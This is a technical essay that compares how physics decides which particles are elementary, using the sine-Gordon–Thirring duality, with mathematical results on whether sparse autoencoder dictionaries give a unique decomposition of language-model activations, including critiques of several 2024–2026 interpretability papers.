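One can picture βφ as the angle of each pendulum in a long row joined by springs. In the state of lowest energy, they all hang straight down. A small ripple along the row corresponds to the particle of the field φ. This particle is a boson, meaning that any number of them can share one state. The number β sets how strongly the ripples affect each other.

The row can also contain a twist. Suppose the pendulums at the far left hang down, those further along lean more and more, and those at the far right hang down again after one full turn. Nobody can undo this twist by nudging a few pendulums. In the field, φ rises from 0 to 2π/β:

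φ(x) = (4/β) arctan e^(m(x − a))

This lump, centred at *a*, is a soliton. It travels without changing shape and has an antisoliton that turns the other way. When β is small, its mass is about 8m/β². It is not elementary by the Lagrangian criterion, because the sine-Gordon Lagrangian has a field for the ripples but none for the soliton.

The Thirring model has a field ψ for a fermion, a particle that cannot share its state with another of the same kind. Fermions and antifermions interact when they meet at a point, with a strength *g*. In 1975 the physicist Sidney Coleman argued that this model is equivalent to the sine-Gordon model if the two strengths, or couplings, satisfy

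β²/4π = 1/(1 + g/π)

Under this translation, the elementary fermion of the Thirring model is the soliton of the sine-Gordon model. The density of fermions at a point corresponds, up to a sign convention, to β/2π times the slope of φ there. Summing the density along the whole line gives the number of fermions minus the number of antifermions in the Thirring model, and the number of full turns in the sine-Gordon model.

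A field of bosons can produce a fermion, which Torrielli explains through scattering. When two solitons have the same velocity, their scattering amplitude is −1, which makes the wave function of the pair vanish. Two solitons therefore cannot occupy the same state of motion, like fermions.

The translation also works in the other direction. In the Thirring model, a fermion and an antifermion attract each other if *g* is positive, and they can bind into bosons. With the soliton's mass as the unit, the masses of these bosons are

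M_k = 2 sin(kξ/2), where ξ = (β²/8)/(1 − β²/8π)

for every whole number *k* from 1 up to, but not including, 8π/β² − 1. Torrielli reports that physicists believe the formula to be exact. It gives the following values:

| β²/4π | *g* | Mass of the lightest boson | Kinds of boson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.3 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.92 | 1 |
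| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

At *g* = 0.35 the lightest boson weighs slightly less than the two fermions that form it, so it looks like a loosely bound pair, much like the deuteron. At *g* = 28.3 the binding cancels 92% of the fermions' mass, as it would in Fermi and Yang's pion. At that point, the sine-Gordon model describes a light elementary boson that interacts weakly with others of its kind. Torrielli cautions that the particle of the field φ and the lightest bound state are not the same object in general, but their masses agree as β approaches zero. The table shows no point at which the boson stops being composite and becomes elementary.

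### Why strong coupling becomes weak

The formula that links the couplings sends a small β to a large *g*. To see why this helps, expand the sine-Gordon potential for small β:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² − (1/24)m²β²φ⁴ + …

The first term describes ripples that pass through each other freely, and the later ones are small corrections, so physicists can use perturbation theory to calculate the scattering of bosons from a few terms. In the Thirring model, the same method gives an expansion in powers of *g*, which is useless when *g* is 28. Near β² = 4π, the Thirring expansion becomes the useful one, because the corrections in the sine-Gordon model are no longer small, while the fermions hardly interact. At *g* = 0 they do not interact at all.

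This is also why the soliton is hard to find in the sine-Gordon theory. Its mass grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero, so a physicist who starts from small ripples and adds corrections one at a time never finds it.

### How exact the equivalence is

Coleman compared the sine-Gordon and massive Thirring models by expanding both around zero mass. Mathematicians later proved their equivalence in particular cases. *Massless Sine-Gordon and Massive Thirring Models* (2007) proved it when the sine-Gordon interaction and the Thirring mass term act only within a finite region. *The Coleman correspondence at the free fermion point* (2020) removed that restriction for one value of the coupling. At this value, the Thirring fermions are free even though the corresponding sine-Gordon bosons interact.

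*Sine-Gordon =/= Massive Thirring, and Related Heresies* (1992) raised a more basic objection to the word "exact", arguing that the models have identical correlation functions for some of their fields but differ as wholes. For example, their energy levels differ if space is finite. Coleman's own dictionary covers only combinations with no net charge, and no local field in the sine-Gordon model creates a single soliton. Strictly, then, the duality relates only the parts that the models share. This doesn't settle which particle is elementary, because the neutral boson, which the two models describe differently, belongs to the shared part.

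### Electric and magnetic charge

A better-known duality concerns electricity and magnetism. In empty space, Maxwell's equations stay the same if one replaces the electric field **E** by the magnetic field **B**, and **B** by −**E**. To keep this symmetry when charges are present, one has to add magnetic charges, which nobody has observed in isolation. Paul Dirac showed in 1931 that quantum mechanics permits them if every electric charge *e* and magnetic charge *g* satisfy

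eg = 2πnħc

where *n* is a whole number and *c* is the speed of light. A small electric charge therefore goes with a large magnetic one.

In 1977, Claus Montonen and David Olive conjectured that certain quantum field theories have two equivalent formulations, one in which electrically charged particles are elementary and magnetic ones are solitons, and one in which these roles are exchanged. The symmetry of Maxwell's equations and the consistency of Dirac's condition are established, but the equivalence of the two formulations is a conjecture.

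### The shared core as the candidate for reality

Castellani and De Haro (2019), in *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence*, conclude from such cases that the distinction between elementary and composite is "a feature of the theory's descriptive apparatus". Physicists use it to decide where to start a calculation, and it does not correspond to a literal division of the world into wholes and parts. Each model contains both the fermion and the boson, and only their roles change. On this reading, the candidates for reality are the features that the dual theories share. For the two models, these are the particles with their masses and charges, the shared fields and the way the particles scatter, but not a list of which particles are basic.

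A duality does not force anyone to accept the shared-core reading. De Haro and Cinti distinguish it from an external interpretation, in which features found in only one theory also describe the world. Someone could hold that the world consists of a boson field and that fermions are only twists in it. The Thirring model would then describe a different possible world. This position is coherent, but it requires a fact that no measurement of the shared quantities could reveal. Castellani and De Haro think the shared-core reading is natural for only some dualities, but they accept it for these two models.

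Another reply is that the particles in the better explanation are the elementary ones. At β²/4π = 0.1, the boson description accounts for scattering in a few terms, while the fermion description needs infinitely many, so perhaps the bosons really are elementary there. Castellani and De Haro agree that the boson description works better in that regime. They deny that a duality is just a translation, like one from English into French, because it can turn an intractable problem into a tractable one. They call the description that works more fundamental in that regime, but only in the sense that physicists can predict more with it.

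The value of the coupling determines which expansion works, so this advantage is more than a matter of taste. But it doesn't sharply divide the elementary from the composite, because the bosons' advantage fades gradually as β²/4π approaches 0.5. At that point *g* is about 3.1 and β² about 6.3, so neither expansion is obviously better.

### An argument that nothing is exactly "made of" anything

The dualities concern special theories, whereas Peterken's case against an exact notion of composition covers quantum field theory in general. He sets three requirements that any such notion must meet:

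- If X is made of A and B, one must be able to refer to A and B unambiguously while X exists.
- If A is made of B, then B is not made of A, whether directly or through a longer circle.
- The answer must not depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a theorist splits the Hamiltonian.

A standard calculation shows how the last requirement can fail. Physicists compute how an electron travels by adding up diagrams, and in some of these a W boson appears briefly. The size of that contribution depends on a bookkeeping convention, the renormalisation scheme, and in one common scheme it vanishes for a freely moving electron. The contribution therefore does not establish that the electron partly consists of a W boson.

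His main argument relies on the poles of the scattering matrix rather than on such diagrams. The scattering matrix is the complete set of amplitudes for incoming particles to scatter into outgoing ones. He assumes that all poles have the same status and concludes that no object corresponding to a pole can be part of another such object.

The weak point in Peterken's argument is the inference that if objects have equal status, none is part of another. A brick and a wall exist in the same way, but the brick is still part of the wall. Peterken therefore also needs to claim that poles carry too little information to put objects in order. That is plausible for a single pole, but the scattering matrix also contains relations between poles. Torrielli explains that in models such as sine-Gordon, if particles 1 and 2 form a bound state, their amplitudes for scattering off a third particle determine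 how the bound state scatters off it. The matrix therefore connects a bound state to its constituents, whatever the status of their poles.

These relations still do not meet all of Peterken's requirements. The second-lightest boson of the sine-Gordon model appears as a bound state of a soliton and an antisoliton, and also as a bound state of two of the lightest bosons. In the Lee–Yang model, which has only one kind of particle, that particle is a bound state of itself. The Lee–Yang model is a weak counterexample on its own because it violates the rule that probabilities must add up to one, but the sine-Gordon model obeys that rule. So Peterken's inference fails as he states it, but there are better reasons for his conclusion that there is no exact and unique list of parts.

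Peterken's approximate notion of parts works best for objects whose mass is just below the combined mass of their parts, known as the threshold. As an object's mass approaches the threshold, the distribution of its electric charge and similar quantities approaches the sum of the distributions for the separate parts, and the object interacts almost as if it were those parts. This can favour one account of an object's parts over another. At β²/4π = 0.25, the second-lightest boson has a mass of 0.868, while two of the lightest bosons have a combined mass of 0.890 and a soliton and an antisoliton have a combined mass of 2. The binding energy is therefore 2.5% of the combined mass if the parts are two light bosons and 57% if they are a soliton and an antisoliton, so "a pair of light bosons" is by far the better approximation.

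Peterken doubts that usefulness of this kind can make parts exactly real. He considers a criterion, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well. He compares composition to a checkerboard pattern in a noisy grid of small squares. Whether the pattern belongs in a theory of the grid depends on how much error we tolerate. But once someone states the tolerance, the grid determines whether the pattern meets it.

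### Where the descriptions agree

At β²/4π = 0.5, both models contain a charged particle, its antiparticle and only two neutral bosons. The lighter boson has exactly the same mass as the charged particle, and the heavier one has 1.73 times that mass. Both models give the same probabilities for the outcomes of every collision between these particles.

Whether a particle is elementary here depends on which model a physicist uses, but that does not make the label arbitrary. A physicist may start from the boson field or the fermion field. The chosen Lagrangian then determines which particles have their own fields, and the relation between β and *g* determines which theory of the other kind matches it.

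## When mathematics guarantees a single decomposition

A physicist who works with the sine-Gordon and Thirring models has two exact descriptions to choose from. An analyst who decomposes activations has infinitely many, because one can scramble any dictionary in the way that Joshi and colleagues scrambled an autoencoder's code. If every activation x satisfies x = Az, where the columns of *A* are the directions in a dictionary and *z* lists their strengths, then for any invertible matrix *R* it is also true that

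x = (AR)(R⁻¹z)

The columns of *AR* form a new dictionary, and R⁻¹z lists the strengths that go with it.

The model's outputs do not remove the freedom. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for each possible next token. Replacing *h* with *Rh* and *W* with *WR*⁻¹, where *R* is any invertible matrix, leaves every score the same but can change the angles between directions in activation space. Two models can therefore behave identically even if two directions are perpendicular in one and the corresponding directions are 60 degrees apart in the other.

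### Sparsity as the extra assumption

Getting a single decomposition requires an assumption about its form. The usual assumption is sparsity, which means that each activation uses at most *K* of the dictionary's *M* directions, where *K* is much smaller than *M*. Most choices of *R* violate sparsity.

The simplest uniqueness result applies when the analyst already knows the dictionary A. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that if every set of 2*K* directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then no activation *x* has two different descriptions that each use *K* directions or fewer. If *z* and *z′* are two such descriptions of *x*, then A(z − z′) = 0. Because z − z′ has at most 2*K* nonzero entries, the left side is a weighted sum of at most 2*K* directions. These directions are independent, so the sum can be zero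 only if every weight is zero, which means *z* = *z′*.

The result applies to the toy dictionary d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for *K* = 1 but not for *K* = 2, because any two of these directions are independent but all three together are not. For example, the activation (2.2, 1.6) has two descriptions that each use two directions.

Nobody can check every set of 2*K* directions in a large dictionary. A cruder test uses only the largest overlap μ between any two directions, where the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. Descriptions are unique if

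μ < 1/(2K − 1)

For *K* = 32, every overlap must be below 0.016, which is about the typical overlap of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary that fails this strict test may still give unique descriptions.

The problem is harder when the analyst must also learn the dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gave one of the classical answers. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that, if the strengths vary richly enough, only one dictionary with exactly *M* directions and description length *K* rebuilds the data, apart from the order of the directions. But nobody knows *M* or *K* for a language model, and analysts routinely compare dictionaries of different sizes.

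### Three lines in a plane

Suppose all the data lie on three lines that leave the origin at 0°, 45° and 90°, and strengths cannot be negative, as in an SAE. The 0° line might contain French texts that are not recipes, the 90° line recipes in other languages, and the 45° line French recipes. A dictionary with one direction along each line can rebuild every point using a single direction, so *M* = 3 and *K* = 1. No other dictionary can rebuild every point with the same *M* and *K*, because a single direction can produce only the points on its own line.

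A dictionary with directions at 0° and 90° is also exact. It rebuilds the French recipe at (1, 1) as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). This dictionary has one direction fewer but sometimes uses two for a single point. Other dictionaries are exact too:

| Directions | Size of the dictionary | Most directions used for one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 45°, 90° | 3 | 1 |
| 0°, 90° | 2 | 2 |
| −10°, 100° | 2 | 2 |
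| 0°, 45°, 70°, 90° | 4 | 1 |

The last dictionary is clearly wasteful because it contains an unused direction. The choice between the first two is less clear, because one has fewer parts and the other gives shorter descriptions.

### A theorem about dictionaries of different sizes

Peng and colleagues extend uniqueness to comparisons of this kind. They start from a postulate about *f*(*x*), the vector that a model computes for a text *x*. They suppose that there is an "atomic" dictionary such that, for every text,

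f(x) = Az(x)

Here *A* has *M* directions of length one, and *z*(*x*) has at most *K* nonzero strengths, all positive. There must also be a positive constant γ such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. This condition is stronger than Donoho and Elad's because it also prevents 2*K* directions from nearly cancelling.

The postulate limits which directions can be atoms together. If *K* is 2 or more, no atom can be a weighted sum of two others, because the three would be linearly dependent. So "French", "recipe" and a "French recipe" direction halfway between them can all be atoms only in a model where one atom is enough for every text, as in the three-line example.

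The theorem also requires the strengths to vary enough. For any *K* atoms, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all the strengths found in texts that activate no other atoms. For *K* = 1, this only requires one nonzero point on each line. For *K* = 2, every pair of atoms has to occur together in infinitely many proportions.

Now consider a rival dictionary with *m* directions that uses at most *k* of them per text. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these conditions holds:

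- it has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary (*m* = *M* and *k* = *K*);
- it has shorter descriptions (*k* < *K*), whatever its size;
- it is smaller and its descriptions are less than twice as long (*m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*).

Their Theorem 1 states that if *z* is rich, any efficient dictionary that rebuilds every *f*(*x*) exactly must be the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its directions. No dictionary can therefore have shorter descriptions, and one with fewer directions than the atomic dictionary must use at least 2*K* of them for some text. Peng and colleagues compare this to a vocabulary in which *K* words are enough for any situation. Someone who gives up one word will need twice as many words for some situation, even if they can redefine all the others.

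The proof begins with the texts that use a given set of *K* atoms. The rival dictionary describes each of these texts with some set of *k* directions, and it has only finitely many such sets. Because of richness, finitely many smaller subspaces cannot contain all these texts, so a single set of *k* rival directions must span everything the *K* atoms span, which requires *k* to be at least *K*. If the two dictionaries have the same size and description length, their spans match one to one, and each atom lies along the line where two suitably chosen spans intersect.

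To rule out a smaller rival, the proof links each atom to the rival directions that rebuild it. Hall's marriage theorem gives a condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another. Peng and colleagues found a new way to establish this condition, and their method works whenever *k* is below 2*K*. Each atom then has its own partner among the rival directions, so the rival cannot be smaller. The researchers used AI to prove the final statements and checked the results in the proof checker Lean.

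### What the theorem leaves open

In the three-line example, *K* = 1, so a dictionary of two directions, such as the one at 0° and 90°, must sometimes use both. The theorem is therefore consistent with both this dictionary and the atomic one, and it does not specify how much longer a description may become to save one direction. It also does not determine which dictionary to choose among those with longer descriptions, which include the one at −10° and 100°.

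The result also depends on measuring description length by the worst case. If only one text in a million were a French recipe, the smaller dictionary would still have a description length of two, although its average description length would be barely above one. An analyst who cared about the average might well prefer the smaller dictionary.

With many dimensions, saving directions usually costs much more. Peng and colleagues show that for almost every choice of *M* directions in *d* dimensions, a smaller dictionary with *m* directions, where *m* is still greater than *d*, needs

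k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

With 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth fewer directions would sometimes have to use at least 411 of them. Van Kolck similarly called a particle elementary because a theory without a field for it would need infinitely many matched interactions. But "almost every choice" refers to directions picked at random, and training might produce related directions. The bound also applies only to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

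Richness is a demanding condition. It fails if two atoms exclude each other, as "entirely in French" and "entirely in Korean" do, or if one atom occurs only with another, as "labrador" does with "dog". When *K* is 2 or more, it also fails for every finite set of texts, because finitely many lines through the origin can cover finitely many points. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so strictly speaking the theorem describes an idealised model. Later theorems by Peng and colleagues use other conditions and allow for dictionaries that are too small or only approximately right.

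### An inner product computed from the dictionary

Hu and colleagues also look for atoms but define them differently. Their atoms must rebuild every activation, only a few may be active at a time, and any two must be nearly perpendicular. Since ordinary angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, they measure angles with an inner product that they derive from the atoms themselves. The ordinary inner product of two vectors is uᵀv, and theirs is

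⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀSv, where S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹

and the columns of *D* are the atoms. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, this makes them exactly perpendicular. A larger set cannot all be perpendicular, so the definition allows small overlaps.

Hu and colleagues score candidate units on two criteria. Faithfulness, *R*², is the share of the variation in the activations that the units reproduce. Stability, *q*\*, measures how close the units come to meeting the uniqueness condition μ < 1/(2K − 1). A single bad pair of directions could break that condition, so they leave out the largest overlaps and the longest descriptions. A *q*\* of 95% means the condition holds without the top 5% of each.

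They compared neurons, the latents of publicly available SAEs and their own atoms in three language models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. The averages were:

| Units | Faithfulness (*R*²) | Stability (*q*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of public SAEs ("features") | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

To find the atoms, they trained JumpReLU SAEs on the activations produced by the names of about 20,000 people, places and other entities. They justify the thresholds in these SAEs with a theorem that a threshold can separate active atoms from inactive ones if the weakest active atom is strong enough compared with the interference from the others. The theorem shows that an SAE with the right atoms in its decoder would work, but not that training has to find those atoms, so it does not make them identifiable in the usual sense.

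Hu and colleagues conclude that language models contain fundamental units, but the two scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. On the conference page for *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, they explain that a good atom should "stay clear when the model sees different text", but they calculate the stability score, *q*\*, within a single dictionary. Despite its name, the score therefore does not measure agreement between training runs, and two SAEs could both score 99.8% without sharing any direction.

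A score near 100% also doesn't establish uniqueness within one dictionary, because the uniqueness theorem requires every pair of atoms to stay within the limit. For Gemma2-2B the average score is 99.74%, and the atoms in one layer are numbered as high as 36,035. That many atoms form about 650 million pairs, so the remaining 0.26% means around 1.7 million pairs could exceed the limit.

A more basic problem is that the inner product comes from the dictionary it is supposed to test. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), which have an ordinary overlap of 0.6. The formula gives

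S = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Under this inner product, d₁ and d₃ both have length one and are exactly perpendicular. The pair d₁ and d₂ is just as perpendicular under its own inner product. The same is true of any *n* independent directions in *n* dimensions. They rebuild every activation and have no overlap, so they score 100% on both criteria, however many of them each activation uses. A dictionary *A* of this size and its scrambled version *AR* therefore both get perfect scores, and the freedom to choose *R* remains. In the three-line example, the dictionary of three directions and the one at 0° and 90° also both score 100% on each criterion.

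If neurons are the coordinates of the activation, they should also score 100%. Their published stability of 0.5% would then require an inner product from another source, such as the one Hu and colleagues estimate from the activations in a separate experiment.

With more atoms than dimensions, the criteria exclude some dictionaries, but the inner product still keeps most overlaps small. Any 8,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions have a typical (root mean square) overlap of about 0.02 if their lengths are equal under the new inner product. With nine active atoms, about the number that Hu and colleagues report in one comparison, the limit on overlaps is 0.059. A high *q*\* is therefore partly a result of how they measure it.

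A separate experiment by Hu and colleagues was meant to show that the inner product captures the model's real geometry. The angles between the activations of randomly chosen entities, measured in the ordinary way, are centred well away from 90 degrees. With *S* estimated from 100,000 other activations, the angles were centred on 90 degrees in every model tested. But this estimate rescales the activations by the inverse of their own average spread, which removes any direction they all share. Almost any large collection of vectors in many dimensions would behave the same way.

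The faithfulness score has a different weakness. The dictionary had over 36,000 directions for about 20,000 entities, so it could have rebuilt the activations perfectly by giving each entity its own direction, whatever the model had computed. The SAEs did not do exactly this, since each activation used several atoms. But Hu and colleagues found that larger datasets need larger dictionaries for accurate reconstruction. If a model had a fixed set of atoms, the required dictionary size should eventually stop growing.

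The comparison with public SAEs is also uneven, because their developers trained them on continuous text rather than names. Hu and colleagues trained their own ordinary ReLU SAEs on nine layers of Gemma2-2B. These averaged 94% on faithfulness and 57% on stability, so the training data probably explain much of the public SAEs' low faithfulness.

Hu and colleagues accept that uniqueness does not guarantee meaning, so they tested for meaning separately. They asked GPT-5.2 how many of the entities that activate a unit belong to one category, and the atoms scored higher than neurons and public latents. One atom in Gemma2-9B responds to Honolulu, Mauna Kea and Aloha Stadium. However, an atom in an early layer of Gemma2-2B responds to Beijing, Seoul, the biblical book 1 Maccabees and the choreographer Ulysses Dove.

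### When a sparse autoencoder meets the conditions

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce almost the same dictionary and the same strengths, apart from order and sign. This definition avoids the question of whether a model has true atoms.

They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough for this. Their counterexample uses four directions in one plane, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The point (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first two vectors and twice the sum of the last two. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary and equally small errors, yet activate entirely different latents for the same input.

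To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. It requires that for some small δ

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

so that combinations of directions neither cancel nor reinforce each other too much. The classical version covers every possible combination of a given number of latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that actually arise when one pools the active latents of two inputs. They also assume that the data are varied enough. For each latent, some pairs of inputs must have that latent in common and no other, and the strengths of the active latents must vary independently enough to fill a region of space.

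If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct the data with an error of at most ε, their dictionaries and strengths differ by amounts that shrink to zero as ε does. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, they found that their original assumption about the strengths was too weak and replaced it. A "labrador" latent that never occurs without a "dog" latent still violates the conditions, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog".

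The requirement of a small error matters in practice. On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions, Nelson and colleagues' best design had a reconstruction error of 0.001, and separate runs found nearly the same dictionary. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, its error was 0.148, and the runs agreed much less. They suspect the main difficulty is training but acknowledge that their dictionaries may also be too small for real activations.

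*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives properties that any dictionary minimising the usual loss must have, assuming an ideal encoder but nothing about how the data arose. In such a dictionary, no latent can be active only when another is, so "dog" and "labrador" cannot both be latents. Replacing them with mutually exclusive latents, such as "labrador" and "other dogs", lowers the loss. The absence of a general "dog" latent in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the feature, since minimising the loss would have removed that latent anyway.

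Dorrell tested this condition on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used to train the SAE, he found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. He did find violations when he applied the SAE to computer code or to French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loanwords was active so often on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So a dictionary that is optimal for one dataset need not be optimal for another, even for the same model.

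Dorrell also shows that, with no limit on dictionary size, the loss favours a separate direction for every line from the origin that contains data. (He measures these lines from the SAE's constant offset, which is zero here.) If an activation uses two different directions, giving it its own direction always lowers the total strength, as the "French recipe" latent did in the toy SAE. For the three-line data, the loss therefore favours the dictionary of three directions.

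Hardly any two real activations lie on the same line, so the result is roughly one latent per activation, which makes the dictionary a lookup table. The loss singles out this table almost uniquely, but the table does not explain how the model combines anything. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theorem, because richness requires infinitely varied combinations when *K* is at least 2, and no finite lookup table can rebuild them all.

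The theorems determine a model's parts only if one accepts a postulate about their form, much as a physicist can list the elementary particles only after choosing a Lagrangian. If activations are sparse sums of well-separated atoms, and the inputs are rich enough, an analyst can choose a different decomposition only by accepting much longer descriptions or a needlessly large dictionary. Whether a trained model's activations have this form is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues note that their theorem does not prove that atoms exist. They add that one could even take its strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate, since SAEs in practice find different latents in different settings.

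## What changes when the dictionary is made larger

The latents an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. If a network has a fixed set of parts, a larger dictionary should keep the parts a smaller one found and add those it missed. If the parts come from the method, a larger dictionary may just replace one set with another. Experiments have found both additions and replacements.

### Splitting and absorption

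Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image file, as a string of ordinary characters. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a latent active on base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary (ASCII) text. This is the original example of feature splitting. Some other splits use up space in the dictionary and explain less. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) mentions dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

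Feature absorption happens within a single dictionary. For example, a latent that is active on words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduces the effect with four artificial features, one of which occurs only when another does. The SAE's latent for the general feature had the right direction but was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. The latent for the specific feature pointed along the sum of both features' directions. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss.

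Absorption reduces total latent strength in the same way as the "French recipe" latent in the toy SAE, because one latent along the sum of two directions needs less strength than two separate latents. The general latent then needs to activate only where the specific feature is absent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow latents covers the cases the others don't.

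He also explains why an SAE sometimes uses two latents for one quantity. Some SAEs for the Gemma 2 models contain pairs of latents that point in exactly opposite directions and are each active on 10% to 50% of inputs. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so if a quantity is often above and often below its typical value, the SAE needs one latent for each side. The pairs disappear when researchers use an activation function that allows negative strengths.

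### Moving latents between dictionaries

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, and each later one had twice as many as the last, up to 98,304. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so the researchers could add the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the added latent is "novel", because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, both SAEs already represent the same thing and the sum counts it twice. They call such a latent a "reconstruction" latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

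Leask and colleagues could not test every combination, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller one. In GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually lowered the smaller SAE's error. When they compared the second-smallest SAE with the smallest, 657 of its 1,536 latents were below 0.7, and adding them all cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. When they compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a close counterpart, so variation between training runs probably accounts for few of the novel latents.

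Adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest converted the SAE with 768 latents, in steps, into the one with 12,288. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but there the useful threshold between a new latent and a finer version of an old one was a cosine similarity of 0.4. The analyst therefore has to estimate this threshold for each model.

The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with the smallest SAE to 1.14 with the largest, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. The error was still falling at the last doubling, so even the SAE with 49,152 latents was incomplete.

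### Compounds of smaller latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs were each close to two or more latents in a smaller SAE. Splitting alone does not explain this, because a latent produced by a split should have one parent. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate a possible explanation. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

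If the directions are perpendicular and every colour and shape has strength 1, both dictionaries rebuild a blue square exactly. The total strength is 2 in the dictionary with six latents and √2, or about 1.41, in the one with nine, so a sparsity penalty favours the compounds once the dictionary is large enough to hold them. This is true even if colour and shape are independent in the data and the network computes them separately.

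The compound latents reconstruct activations exactly only because the strengths are fixed. If an image contains a blue square with "square" at half strength, the "blue square" latent no longer points in the same direction as the activation. Even when scaled to fit as well as possible, it leaves 10% of the activation's squared length unexplained. The six-latent dictionary still reconstructs the activation exactly. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires the strengths of atoms to vary richly, so it doesn't cover the fixed-strength case.

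Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". It rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt the latent for the Android operating system from meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

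To check these decompositions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse.

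However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained variance could include a component specific to Einstein. With only 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE could not represent each latent separately, so it would have missed most such components even if they existed. The experiment is good evidence that the "Einstein" latent shares components with other latents, but it does not show that the latent contains nothing else.

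Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and they advise analysts to try several sizes for each task. They tested how well a single latent could predict a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, and found that the effect of dictionary size differed between datasets. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

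### Why common atoms should persist

Peng and colleagues assume instead that activations really are sparse sums of *M* atoms. Their Theorem 2, which they call the recovery principle, states that under certain conditions an SAE with fewer than *M* latents recovers the most common atoms.

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, with the atoms numbered from the commonest to the rarest. For a dictionary of size *m*, the tail mass is the combined prevalence of the atoms that do not fit:

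T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

The theorem guarantees recovery of every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*.

The guarantee comes from comparing two errors. A dictionary can hold just the *m* most common atoms, so the smallest possible error is at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary that lacks a common atom describes the texts containing it badly, which adds an error roughly proportional to *p*ᵢ. If *p*ᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), that dictionary cannot be close to the best one.

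The difficult part of the proof is showing that a dictionary cannot avoid this penalty by describing the same few atoms with many different combinations of latents. Peng and colleagues show that nearby activations must use nearly the same latents. One set of latents therefore has to cover a sizeable region of the activations those atoms produce, which it can do only if it spans almost the same space as the atoms.

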